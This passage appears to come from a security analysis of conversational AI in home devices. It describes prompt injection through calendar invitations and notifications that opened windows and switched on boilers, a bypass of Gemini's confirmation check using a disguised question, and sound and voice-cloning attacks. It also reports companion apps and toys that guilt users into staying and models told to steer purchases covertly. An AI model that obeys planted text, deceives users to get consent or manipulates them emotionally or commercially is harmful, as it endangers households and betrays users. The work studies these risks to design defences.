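A simpler remedy is to have the oven show the setting and wait for someone to press a "start" button. The request rule's trusted base then no longer includes the wake word detector, recogniser, model, command program or account. It still includes the display, the button, the firmware and the maker's ability to send updates. This remedy doesn't work for someone who wants to start the oven while away from home.

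This also clears up an apparent contradiction in *SoK*, which treats a language model as an untrusted generator of code but lists the model's weights (its parameters) in the trusted computing base. Both descriptions can be correct for the same oven. A good range check keeps the model outside the base for the temperature limit, but without the button or something like it, the model is inside the base for the request rule.

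### One good assistant or nine weak control programs

One objection to this counting is that the quality of software matters more than the quantity. A company that is good at making ovens may be bad at writing software, and may stop fixing it a few years after the sale. A large assistant company has security staff and can repair one service for millions of homes at once. A home might therefore be safer with one huge, well-maintained assistant than with nine small control programs from nine makers.

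To test this with invented numbers, suppose a home has nine connected devices, each maker's control software has a 5% chance of a serious fault in a year, and the shared assistant has a 1% chance. With the makers' software alone, the home can expect 0.45 faulty devices a year. If the assistant completely replaces that software, the figure falls to 0.09, though a serious fault in the assistant makes all nine devices fail together. But if the assistant runs on top of the makers' software, each device depends on both, so its chance of a fault rises to 5.95% and the expected number of faulty devices rises to 0.54.

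So the objection works only if the assistant removes enough bad software from the chain. On these numbers, it would have to cut the risk from each maker's own software from 5% to about 4% to break even. It can't replace the firmware, which has to switch the element on and off wherever the command comes from. If the assistant's cloud service sends commands through the oven maker's cloud service, it doesn't replace that service either. The case is stronger for a hub that controls the oven directly over the home network, provided that the owner can close their account with the maker and still get updates.

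Software that a large company maintains well can still have design faults, as Samsung's SmartThings did. A fault in a shared service can affect every home that uses it.

Even where sharing is better, the argument favours well-maintained software in general, not conversational models in particular. The same company could maintain a shared narrow recogniser with the same staff and repair it just as quickly. A general model would need a further advantage, which may be accuracy. It can take into account that a frozen lasagne needs more than fourteen minutes, so it might mistake "forty" for "fourteen" less often than a pattern matcher does.

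## Tracing how outsiders can give the device orders

A general model may recognize "forty" correctly more often than a pattern matcher does, but that doesn't protect against orders from someone with no right to give them. Outsiders can plant written orders in something an assistant will read, or play sounds to its microphone. Planted text works only if a model interprets it, while most of the sound attacks also work on narrow voice control.

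### How planted text reaches a boiler

Suppose an assistant can read the family calendar and control the boiler. An indirect prompt injection, like the one imagined earlier in a school schedule, would go through these steps:

1. An outsider sends an invitation whose title contains an instruction to the assistant. Depending on the owner's settings, it may appear in the calendar before anyone has accepted it.
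2. Someone in the house asks the assistant what is on this week.
3. The assistant fetches the week's entries and adds them to the text the model is working from, which already contains the maker's instructions and the person's question.
4. The model should treat the title as something to read out. If it treats the title as an instruction, it generates a command to turn on the boiler.
5. The home-control service receives a valid command from the owner's account and carries it out.

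The assistant is a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler, but it is harder to fix. A compiler receives file names in a known place, so a designer can attach an access right to each one. A model receives everything as one run of text, and only its training determines which parts it obeys. A developer can put markers around the outside text, but the model may ignore them, and an outsider may imitate them.

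The boiler in this example has no model or microphone, so removing conversation from it would change nothing. The attack works only because one assistant has permission both to read text that outsiders can write and to control the boiler, so taking away either permission would stop it.

### Fourteen attacks on Gemini

In *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025), Nassi, Cohen and Yair tried this on Gemini on the web, the Gemini phone app and Google Assistant, all of which Google had already released. They attacked only their own accounts and homes, using emails, calendar invitations and shared documents. They sorted 14 attack scenarios into five classes and rated the risk of each.

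| Class | How it works | Scenarios and risk |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | Planted text changes what the assistant says for the rest of the conversation | Phishing (very high), abusive speech (high), spam (medium) |
| Long-term memory poisoning | Planted text enters the memory kept between conversations | Disinformation (low) |
| Tool misuse | The part of the assistant that read the text also acts on it | Deleting or adding calendar events (medium) |
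| Automatic agent invocation | Text read by one part leads another part to act | Opening windows (critical), turning on the boiler (high), switching lights (high) |
| Automatic app invocation | The assistant opens another app on the phone | Streaming video of the user, stealing emails, spreading a worm (all critical); stealing meeting titles (very high); locating the user (high); downloading a file (medium) |

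There is less evidence for two of these, disinformation and the worm. For disinformation, the researchers relied on someone else's published demonstration. They presented the worm, which would mail itself to the victim's contacts, as an extension of the email theft.

The attacks on windows, boiler and lights had to get around the separation between Gemini's agents. A central model plans the work and calls on separate agents for the calendar, the home and so on. The agents can't start one another or see one another's working text, so the calendar agent could not order the home agent to open a window. But the central model receives each agent's output, and the calendar agent's output included the planted title. The title contained instructions for the central model to do nothing until the user said something ordinary, such as "thanks", and then to use the home agent. When the user thanked Gemini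 for reading out the week's events, the window opened.

### Why a window scores worse than a boiler

Nassi and colleagues adapted their scoring from a standard for cars. For impact, they rated each attack on money, daily operations, safety and privacy, from negligible to critical, and kept the highest of the four ratings. For likelihood, they gave six factors up to 3 points each, with more points for an easier attack, and took the average. By their description, most of the attacks needed:

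- a laptop or phone (3 points)
- the skills of a computing graduate (2)
- no particular moment (3)
- the victim's email address (2)
- less than a day's preparation (3)
- something the victim does often, such as asking about the day's meetings (2)

The score is 15 ÷ 6 = 2.5, and 2.4 or higher means "very likely" on this scale. The label describes how easy an attack is, not how often anyone attempts one.

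Opening the window and turning on the boiler have the same likelihood, so they differ only in impact. Turning on the boiler wastes some money, perhaps for days if the family is away, and the researchers rated its effect on safety as moderate. An open window can let in a burglar, which they rated severe, and can let someone photograph the people inside, which they rated critical for privacy. Only the highest rating counts, so opening the window is critical overall because of the photographs. The burglary risk alone would still put it one step above the boiler.

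An oven would be harder to rate than the boiler. The boiler is rated moderate on the assumption that little happens when it comes on, but an oven can start a fire, and the scale's top safety rating is for outcomes that can threaten life.

The paper's best-known figure is that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk, but its own list has ten such threats out of 14, or 71%. The researchers may have counted the video attack twice because they ran it by both calendar and email, which would give 11 out of 15, or 73%. Either way, they chose the scenarios for being harmful, so the figure isn't the chance that an attack on a household will do serious damage.

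### Google's defences

The researchers reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. In a statement that the researchers printed, Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks. Google nevertheless treated them as urgent. It tightened the handling of links, improved the classifiers that look for planted instructions, and made Gemini ask for confirmation before more kinds of sensitive action, including device control. It then reran the original attacks, with many variations, to check that the defences worked.

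Nassi and colleagues also estimated how much risk would remain under their own proposed defences, which only partly overlap with Google's. One proposal was to run each request twice, with and without the outside text, and, if the results differed, ask the user to confirm the request. They judged that to beat these defences an attacker would need a cluster of graphics processors, doctoral-level skill, inside knowledge of the defences and months of preparation. Their new scores total 7, which divided by 6 gives 1.17, or "unlikely". The risk rating for the window drops from critical to medium, and for the boiler from high to low. None of the 14 scenarios stays above medium.

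This is an estimate for a system that nobody had built, and it falls just inside the lower category, which ends at 1.2. One more point on any of the five factors below the maximum would raise it to 8 ÷ 6 = 1.33, or "moderately likely", and change the window's rating from medium to high.

### A question the user never heard

Or Yair, one of the three researchers, then got past Google's new defences using message notifications. *Gemini’s Secret Affair*, which his employer SafeBreach published in June 2026, describes the method. Gemini can read notifications aloud on Android phones, so anyone who can make one appear, through WhatsApp, Slack or a plain text message, can add text to the model's input.

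Gemini now refused every time Yair used the old method, which was to plant an instruction to open the window after the user's next "yes" or "thanks". But if the planted text made Gemini ask whether to open the window, and the user said yes, the window opened. Yair inferred that Google's check compared the user's last reply with Gemini's last output to see whether a "yes" made sense as permission.

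So he arranged for the check and the user to receive different questions. Gemini put the real question in a language the user didn't speak, or in on-screen text that it didn't read aloud, and then spoke a harmless question. The user answered the harmless question, and the check counted the answer as consent to open the window. People who have their phones read to them are often driving or cooking, so they probably aren't looking at the screen.

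Asking the user before a dangerous action is a good idea. Google's version failed because the model that had read the planted text also worded the question, so the model was part of its own safeguard. The oven's start button, described earlier, doesn't have this weakness because a fixed program writes the text on the display.

Yair also got Gemini to save a false name for the user in its long-term memory and to schedule a task that read out recent messages every evening at eight, both of which the earlier study had tried and failed to do. The memory belongs to the user's account, so something planted through a phone can also affect a smart speaker.

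SafeBreach reported all this on 17 August 2025, and Google confirmed on 14 November that an improved classifier stopped it. The Hacker News found no evidence that anyone had used the technique in the wild. The fix was on Google's servers, so owners had nothing to install. Owners can remove the opening altogether by turning off Gemini's access to notifications.

Yair's success also casts some doubt on the earlier estimate. He worked out the check by trial and error, without inside knowledge and, as far as SafeBreach describes it, without a cluster of processors. Raising the equipment score alone from 1 to 3 would bring the average to 1.5. The comparison is loose, because the estimate covered different defences from Google's, but it suggests that the researchers overestimated the effort an attack takes.

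### How often current models obey planted text

Models have improved a great deal since then. The most useful figures come from a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built from public competitions. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) described one of the competitions, and their co-authors include staff from the British and American government testing institutes and from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Contestants planted instructions in material that an AI agent would read during a task, and Gray Swan kept the attacks that worked on several models.

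Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 gives results for 1,804 of these attacks in 37 scenarios, with goals such as stealing private data or making payments. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a nearly identical set of 1,810. The table shows the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts.

| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
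| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |
| Most other rivals in Anthropic's comparison | 24% to 53% |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because the companies tested with different safeguards switched on. The figures are also from September, before Anthropic released a successor to Fable 5.1 in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

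Most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 came when the model was operating a computer screen, where the success rate was 4.1% within 15 attempts. The rate was 0.0% when it called programs directly, which is closer to what a household assistant does. That is encouraging for homes, but the scenarios cover coding, tool use and computer use, not locks or ovens.

Attackers may succeed more often than the low figures suggest, because the benchmark consists of known attacks and a determined attacker will write new ones. When Gray Swan updated it with new scenarios and attacks, the figure for Opus 5 rose from the 2.0% that The Decoder had reported to 4.8%, although a change in the test's safeguards may account for part of the increase. Automated attackers can also do much better than people. OpenAI's GPT-Red succeeded against the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers.

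Anthropic used an automated attacker from Gray Swan that trains on the same scenarios it will attack, and gave it 200 attempts at each of 40 coding tasks. Against Fable 5.1, 56.87% of the attempts succeeded. With an extra safeguard that inspects incoming text, the rate fell to 12.80%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 tasks. Anthropic regards this as a stress test that is much easier for the attacker than real life, which seems fair, since an outsider usually can't practise on a stranger's household device.

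In that test's run without the extra safeguard, every successful attack went through Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that takes over when a filter blocks Fable 5.1 from answering. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A household assistant may well run on an older or cheaper model than the one at the top of the table, and a buyer usually can't tell which. Its maker should publish an attack success rate for the assistant as sold, including any fallback model.

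Even a very low success rate is a problem when an outsider can send the same text to many homes. A single attempt succeeded against Fable 5.1 0.1% of the time. If an outsider sent one message to a million homes and every assistant read it, about a thousand attempts would succeed on average. The real result would probably be more uneven. Homes that share a model share its weaknesses, so a given message might work in nearly all of them or almost none. Saltzer and Schroeder warned about this danger in their principle of least common mechanism.

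OpenAI has admitted, according to The Decoder, that developers may never fully solve prompt injection. If some attacks always get through, the damage depends on what the assistant is allowed to do after reading the planted text. An oven with narrow voice control can't be attacked through calendar text, because it doesn't read the calendar. The plain-chat oven, which has a general model but no access to a calendar, the web or messages, is just as safe from planted text, though its microphone can still pick up spoken instructions.

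### Orders by sound

A microphone can respond to signals that people in the room can't hear. In 2017, researchers at Zhejiang University demonstrated DolphinAttack, which shifts a recorded command up to ultrasonic frequencies. Imperfections in the microphone's electronics turn part of the signal back into the frequencies of speech, so the recogniser receives an ordinary command while the room seems silent. Two years later, researchers in Michigan and Tokyo pointed a laser at a smart speaker's microphone and varied the laser's brightness in the pattern of a spoken command. The microphone responded as if to sound. The attack worked through a window and from up to about 100 metres away, but it needs a clear line of sight to the microphone.

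In 2022, researchers in Britain and Italy showed that some of Amazon's Echo speakers would also act on a wake word and command played through their own loudspeakers. An attacker who could get such a speaker to play a sound file, for instance over Bluetooth, could then control whatever the speaker controlled.

Other unwanted orders come from the television. In 2017, Burger King ran an advert in which an actor said the wake phrase for Google's assistant and asked about the Whopper. Google Home speakers in viewers' homes began reading out the Wikipedia entry, which pranksters then edited. Within hours, Google stopped its speakers from responding to the advert. The speakers read the pranksters' text aloud but did not take instructions from it, whereas a general assistant that fetched the same page might have followed instructions in the text.

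Devices often receive orders that nobody meant to give. Researchers at Northeastern University and Imperial College London played more than a hundred hours of television programmes to smart speakers and found that ordinary dialogue repeatedly woke them, though they saw no sign of constant recording. A false activation does less on a system with a fixed set of commands, because the next words must also match a command, and most dialogue will produce only an error beep. A general assistant can try to interpret almost any sentence, so it is more likely to act on what it overhears.

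### Cloned voices

Checking who is speaking ought to stop most of these attacks. *Analysis of the security and privacy of smart personal assistants* (Palacios-Castrillo, Palacios and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this check works on an Apple HomePod Mini, an Amazon Echo Show and a Google Home Mini in a quiet living room.

The researchers found that all three devices check the voice only on the wake word. Once the owner has said "Alexa" or "Hey Google", anyone else can finish the sentence, and the device treats the request as the owner's. An attacker therefore needs to imitate only a word or two. A recording of the owner's wake word was enough on all three, although the HomePod accepted it only after the researchers slightly changed the playback speed.

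A clean recording of someone saying the wake word is hard to get, so the researchers also tried four widely available voice-cloning tools. They trained the tools on speech without the wake words, using less than 15 seconds of it for two of them, and ran at least ten trials for each combination.

| Cloning tool | HomePod | Alexa | Google Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resemble.AI | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
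| PlayHT | Rejected | Accepted | Accepted |
| Coqui XTTS v2 | Rejected | Accepted | Accepted |
| SV2TTS | Rejected | Accepted | Rejected |

Synthetic speech that didn't imitate a particular person never passed as the owner. Alexa was the most permissive in other ways too. When a stranger asked it who was speaking, it offered to learn the stranger's voice and then accepted their commands. Before the researchers had registered any voice, it also let them buy something from Amazon without further checks.

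The cloning tools use AI, but they can also be used against devices that don't. The device checks the voice before it interprets the command, so replacing a pattern matcher with a general model would not make the check weaker or stronger. The tests covered purchases, calls, messages and personal information. A successful imitation would presumably do more harm on a speaker that also unlocks the front door. It would add little risk for an oven, because someone close enough to play a cloned voice can usually turn the knob.

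### Which attacks need a general model

The main practical difference between planted text and sound is how close the attacker must be. An attack by sound requires a person or their equipment near the house, unless the sound comes from a broadcast or a file that the speaker plays itself. Planted text can come from anywhere, and sending it to another thousand homes takes almost no extra effort. Most of the attacks that need a general model are therefore also the ones that spread most easily.

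The two kinds can overlap. Nassi and colleagues note that other researchers have concealed instructions in pictures and sound clips, and models that take in images or audio directly may follow them. A plain-chat oven with such a model could act on a sentence from the radio that no pattern matcher would recognise as a command, though it could still do only what its controller allows.

| Attack | Needs a general model? | On narrow voice control | On a general assistant |
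|---|---|---|---|
| Text planted in an invitation, email, document or notification | Yes | Fails, because the system takes orders only from speech | Can trigger anything the assistant may do |
| Confirmation question disguised by planted text | Yes | Fails, because any question has fixed wording | Can work if the model words the question |
| Planted memories or recurring tasks | Yes | Fails for the same reason as other planted text | Can last for months and follow the account to other devices |
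| Instructions hidden in a picture or sound clip | Yes | Fails unless the sound matches a command | Can work if the model takes in images or audio directly |
| Inaudible or laser-borne command | No | Can trigger any command on the list | Can trigger any request the assistant accepts |
| Speaker commanding itself | No | Works if the device responds to its own loudspeaker | Works in the same way, with more possible requests |
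| Broadcast advert | No | Works if the advert contains the wake word and a listed command | Works with any request after the wake word |
| Accidental activation | No | Usually ends in an error beep | More likely to end in an answer or action |
| Recorded or cloned voice | No | Gets past a voice check on the wake word | Gets past the same check, often with more behind it |

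## Judging how a talking device can influence the people in the home

A device can do harm even when nobody has attacked it and every command passes its checks, because people act on what they hear. In the oven's permission table, the loudspeaker's entry for a general assistant was "any sentence". That entry is accurate but doesn't help a tester much, because it covers both a reminder that the chicken is done and an argument about immigration.

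### Filling in the loudspeaker's line

Five questions would make the entry specific enough to judge:

- Who hears the device? A phone usually has one user, but a kitchen speaker has whoever is in the kitchen.
- What may it talk about? A maker can allow every subject, only food, or only the oven's own settings.
- May it speak first? A timer has to, but a suggestion for dinner can wait until someone asks.
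- What does it remember? It could keep nothing, the current exchange, or everything anyone has told it.
- Who pays for what it says? The money may come from the buyer, a subscriber, a shop or an advertiser.

The answers below are plausible ones for each type of device and don't describe particular products.

| | Narrow oven | Plain-chat oven | General speaker | Talking toy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
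| Who hears it | Anyone in the kitchen | Anyone in the kitchen | Anyone in the room | Often one young child, alone |
| Subjects | Settings and errors | Anything | Anything | Anything its filters let through |
| Speaks first | When a timer ends or a fault occurs | The same | Also for reminders, messages and suggestions | To start a game or a chat |
| Remembers | Nothing anyone said | Nothing after the exchange | Past conversations and household facts | The child's name, interests and past chats |
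| Who pays | The buyer | The buyer | The buyer, a subscriber, perhaps a shop | The buyer, often a subscriber too |

A maker can restrict which subjects a device discusses, whether it speaks first and what it remembers, much as the maker can restrict its access to a heater, and a tester can check the result. Restricting the audience is harder because the voice checks on current smart speakers fail easily. Payment belongs on the list, though it isn't a permission in the same sense, because it suggests what the maker may want the device to say, and people in the room can't normally read the maker's instructions to the model.

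### Arguments that change opinions

Most research on persuasion by models concerns politics and uses typed conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults chat with one of 19 models. The models argued for set positions on 707 political issues, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. A few minutes of conversation with GPT-4o shifted opinions 41% further than a 200-word message by the same model. A month later, at least 36% of the conversation's effect remained.

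In these experiments, tailoring arguments to each person made the models only slightly more persuasive. The researchers gave models each participant's starting opinion and reasons, and also trained some of them on personal details such as age and political party. This added 0.43 points to the shift in opinion on average, and never more than 1 point. Telling the models to supply facts and evidence had a larger effect, raising the average shift from 8.34 points under a basic instruction to 10.60. But a household assistant could learn far more from a year of family conversation than the researchers supplied, so the result doesn't show that a long memory is harmless.

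A small model can also influence people. One with 8 billion parameters, which can run on a laptop, moved people by about 6 points before the researchers trained it to persuade.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, later tested newer models against people with proven skill. The toughest opponents were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The models still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Coaching the debaters with the same AI that had beaten them did not close the gap, which closed only when the researchers made the models answer about as briefly and slowly as the debaters, with about 55 words after a 92-second wait. Unrestricted models averaged 294 words and replied in under a second.

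That result helps in judging anything that talks aloud. At 150 words a minute, a 294-word reply takes almost two minutes to speak, and few people will stand in a kitchen and listen. A 55-word reply takes 22 seconds. A speaker that keeps its answers short probably loses much of the advantage models have in text. It could still be persuasive, because the restricted models equalled the coached debaters, who moved people by 9.7 points. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that speech differs from text in other ways, and that people may be more or less persuasive when they talk aloud.

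When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers don't know whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect, which is the main uncertainty for a device that someone talks to every day.

In both studies, the researchers told the models to persuade. An oven maker has little reason to persuade people about immigration, so the risk in a kitchen looks small unless someone with a cause pays for the conversation. The participants were all adults, so the figures can't be applied to a device in a child's room.

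### Appeals to keep talking

Makers of companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with a chatbot, earn more when people stay longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six of these apps respond when a user tries to leave. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with the app before saying goodbye, 200 times per app. Five of the apps sometimes tried to make the user feel guilty, sounded needy or hinted at something worth staying for. They did so after 37.4% of goodbyes on average, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never did, which suggests that this behavior depends on product design and isn't common to all conversational models.

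The researchers measured whether these appeals work. They had 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye. After a plain farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 more messages. After the line "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.60 more messages. Curiosity explained much of that increase, and enjoyment explained none of it. Anger explained some of the extra messages after every type of appeal. The researchers also read 250 conversations that continued after an appeal, and in about three-quarters of them the person repeated that they were leaving.

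De Freitas and colleagues contrast companion apps with Siri and Alexa, which they describe as neutral and transactional. That description still fits an oven, whose maker gains nothing by keeping someone talking. It fits a smart speaker less well now that Alexa+ can talk about almost anything and some customers pay for it monthly.

Talking toys are much closer to companion apps. The US Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), a consumer organisation, tested four in 2025 and reported that two of them sometimes discouraged testers from leaving (quoted in FlowingData, 2025). Common Sense Media (2026), a non-profit that rates children's media, tested the toys Grem, Bondu and Miko 3. CapRadio (2026) reported that toys in those tests agreed when told they were a child's best friend, and replied with phrases like "I really look forward to our chats." Some toys limit free use to 30 hours a month, so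 a child's attachment can lead the family to pay for a subscription.

Common Sense Media also warns that children aged five and under can't reliably tell AI from real people. An adult who finds a chatbot's pleading creepy can leave, but a four-year-old may believe that the toy will be lonely. The toy tests show how the toys respond but not how much longer children stay, so the adult figures are only a rough guide to the effect on children. In a Common Sense Media poll, nearly one in five parents wanted AI toys to be friends or give comfort, although 79% worried about setting limits on their use.

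### Steering what people buy

Models can also persuade people to give away money. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and the chance to donate some of it to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and a model raised it by 21.3 pence, both compared with a chat about something else.

Shopping is more relevant to a kitchen. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular readers of ebooks to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495, and told them they would receive it. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. The last column of the table shows what share of the books participants named as promoted were actually sponsored, with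 a zero for anyone who noticed no promotion.

| How the researchers promoted the books | Chose a sponsored book | Spotted the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

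Moving from a search page to a chat made little difference by itself. The large jump came from instructing the model to persuade, which is why "who pays" deserves its own entry. The labels produced only a small drop, which could be due to chance. People didn't regret their choices much. When offered a dollar in place of the book, participants whom the model had persuaded kept the book about as often as the others, and learning about the promotion lowered that rate by only about five percentage points.

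The models praised sponsored books, but the tactics that best predicted a sponsored choice were raising doubts about the other books and describing them flatly. A speaker without a screen could leave the alternatives out, since people don't want to hear a long list of products read aloud, so the steering might be stronger by voice. But a household that always buys the same milk is harder to steer than someone browsing for a novel, and the participants weren't spending their own money. Salvi and colleagues say it is an open question whether the effect extends to other goods. The risk is real for a speaker that can reorder groceries, and close to nil for an oven with no shop account and no sponsor.

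Some refrigerators already show adverts, though on a screen rather than through speech. Fortune (2025) reported in September that Samsung was testing "promotions and curated advertisements" in the US on some of its Family Hub refrigerators, which cost at least $1,799. The adverts arrived in a software update and appear when the screen is idle. According to SamMobile (2025), they share a panel with the calendar, news and weather, and the panel changes every ten seconds. Samsung's *How to turn off ads on a Family Hub smart fridge* explains how owners can switch them off.

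An advertising picture beside the weather forecast resembles the search-page condition in the book experiment, where promotion had almost no effect. It is more worrying that an update gave advertisers a place on a refrigerator that its owners alone had paid for. Android Authority reported that the same update let the Bixby assistant recognise family members by voice. Samsung would have to decide separately to have the assistant recommend an advertiser's yoghurt to a particular person, but the refrigerator already has the screen, microphone and loudspeaker needed to do it.

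### Unsafe advice

In December 2021, a ten-year-old in the US asked an Amazon Echo for a challenge. Alexa replied with a web page's suggestion to plug a phone charger halfway into a wall outlet and touch a penny to the exposed prongs. Tom's Guide's *Alexa tells 10-year-old to touch penny to outlet* reports that this can cause violent shocks and fires. Amazon said it had fixed the fault, according to East Idaho News' *Amazon’s Alexa tells 10-year-old child to touch penny to exposed plug socket*.

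Alexa was reading out a search result, so this case is not evidence against large language models. A current model might well have recognised the danger. The device could give the answer because it took questions on any subject and read out web text regardless of who was listening, which an oven limited to its own settings could not have done.

General models with children's filters can fail too. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) describes PIRG's 2026 tests of seven talking toys. The GoLabs AI Panda gave a ten-point list of places to find knives at home and explained how to light a match. Alilo's Smart AI Bunny, marketed for children as young as three, told researchers where to look for bleach, batteries and plastic bags. Both also gave sexually explicit answers, and their filters became less reliable as conversations went on.

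FoloToy's Kumma bear did much better. In 2025 it had given instructions for lighting matches and discussed sex at length, and FoloToy suspended sales for a time. A year later, it cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. Makers can evidently improve their filters, but Alilo's bunny failed again even though the company had said it was reviewing the toy after the 2025 tests. A parent in a shop can't tell whether a toy's filters work.

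PIRG's researchers were looking for failures, so their results don't show how often a child would encounter one. Common Sense Media judged 27% of the toys' responses unsuitable for children, but that share depends on what the testers asked, so it has the same limitation.

Filters weaken over long conversations, which helps in comparing the risks of devices in different rooms. Most exchanges with an oven last a sentence or two, whereas a child may talk to a toy for an hour. Ending each toy session after a few minutes would be a simple restriction, though it would reduce the engagement the maker sells. In the kitchen, the more likely danger is a confident wrong answer about food, such as how long cooked rice keeps. Limiting the model to cooking wouldn't prevent that, so the maker would still have to test its food advice.

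On 23 November 2026, more than 155 child safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling AI toys until independent tests showed they were safe. Amazon replied that it requires sellers to obey the law. Ten days later, it was removing many of the toys and bringing in strict controls on new ones, according to Ulanoff (2026) in *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store*. Mortimer (2026) reported in *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny* that at least 28 chatbot toys were on sale in Britain with no evidence of safety testing.

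### What people tell a device

A talking device also collects what people say in reply. Toys may ask children about their daily lives and remember past conversations, according to Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026). People disclosed more to machines that seemed human in earlier research cited by De Freitas and colleagues, and a child has even less reason to hold back when talking to a stuffed toy.

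In January 2026, two security researchers found that Bondu, the maker of a talking plush dinosaur, had left about 50,000 chats between children and their toys open on a web console. Malwarebytes' *An AI plush toy exposed thousands of private chats with children* (2026) reported that anyone with a Gmail account could log in and read the transcripts. HotHardware's *AI Toy Privacy Fumble Exposes 50,000 Private Chat Logs With Kids* listed other exposed data, including names, birth dates and family details. Bondu quickly shut the console and said it had found no sign that anyone else had misused it.

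Bondu failed to check who was logging in, an ordinary mistake that a company selling connected light bulbs could also have made. A leak from an oven with narrow voice control might show what someone cooks and when, but open conversation produces much more sensitive records. The toy doesn't need a permanent transcript in order to talk. If Bondu had deleted each chat when it ended, or kept it for a short time for parents to read, far less would have been exposed.

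Some devices collect more than what people say to them. PIRG found that Curio's Grok rocket and the robotic pet Ropet Kamomo listened to nearby conversations whenever they were on. Ropet also unexpectedly photographed a researcher, even in the mode that is supposed to prevent new photos. In a living room or kitchen, a device like this would record visitors who never agreed to be recorded. These are familiar excess permissions, and a reviewer would find them by listing the device's sensors.

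### False messages in a familiar voice

An attacker who controls what an assistant reads, for instance by planting text in a calendar, may also control what it says. An oven that can play only recorded phrases might then give a false timer alert, but it can't tell someone that their bank has called and needs a code.

Models can make false claims convincing. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it before and after talking with a model that argued for it. In the last of the four studies, the current models produced about 2,580 words per conversation, while participants wrote about 120. A device speaking 150 words a minute would need about 17 minutes to say that much, so this form of persuasion is poorly suited to a kitchen device.

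People's difficulty in spotting falsehoods is a bigger problem for a smart speaker. In the 2026 persuasion experiments, participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false (correlation 0.05). An attacker may need only one short false claim, such as a fake delivery problem or a warning to leave the house. This kind of fraud depends more on who seems to be speaking than on argument. A fair test would count how many people act on a harmless false message from a familiar kitchen speaker, then repeat the message by text from an unknown number.

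Mortimer (2026) reported in *UK Government Urged to Pull AI Teddies From Shelves* that an AI toy had repeated a tester's request for a child to jump off a balcony. Any toy that will repeat a stranger's words in its own voice is dangerous, even if its model never generates anything harmful unprompted.

### Phones already offer this

Nearly every adult with a talking refrigerator also has a phone that can access a conversational model, often a better one. If the model on the phone can already produce arguments, flattery and sales pitches, the refrigerator may seem to add very little influence.

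For adults, this is a good objection. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the amount of persuasive material people encounter varies far more than how persuasive the material is, so the number of extra conversations is a sensible measure. Suppose two adults each talk to a chatbot on their phones for 20 minutes a day. If a new refrigerator takes over five of those 40 minutes and adds two, the household's total rises by 5%, to 42 minutes. The phone may also be more persuasive than the refrigerator, because typed conversations can include longer arguments than most people would listen to.

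The objection is much weaker for children. A four-year-old who has no phone and gets a talking toy may go from no minutes a day talking to a model to 60. The toy might also connect the child to a service meant for older people. One bunny sold for ages three and up could link to ChatGPT, whose terms require users to be at least 13. Parents can put a phone on a high shelf, but a soft toy usually goes to bed with the child. The conversation is also likely to replace play. Brookings' *Why AI toys shouldn't make the list this holiday season* (2026) gives the rule that a good toy is "90% kid and 10% toy". A toy that leads the conversation can easily break that rule.

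Being in a shared room affects how a device can influence people, even when the device isn't a toy. A phone's settings can reflect the age of its owner, but a kitchen speaker may answer a teenager, a grandparent and a visiting six-year-old within ten minutes. The speaker is also always there and can speak without anyone opening an app. For a lonely person at home all day, that could mean many more conversations than in the refrigerator example.

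People may also trust an appliance more than an app because they have relied on ovens and refrigerators for decades. This seems plausible, but the experiments described here don't test it, because none compares the same model in a phone and in an oven. Payment is a clearer difference, since a person who moves a conversation from their own chatbot to the refrigerator is now using a product whose maker may have written different instructions and taken money from different sponsors.

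If the phone on the worktop offers the same conversation, the oven doesn't need it, so the objection also gives makers a reason, under least functionality, to leave it out.

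## Sorting past break-ins by what made them possible

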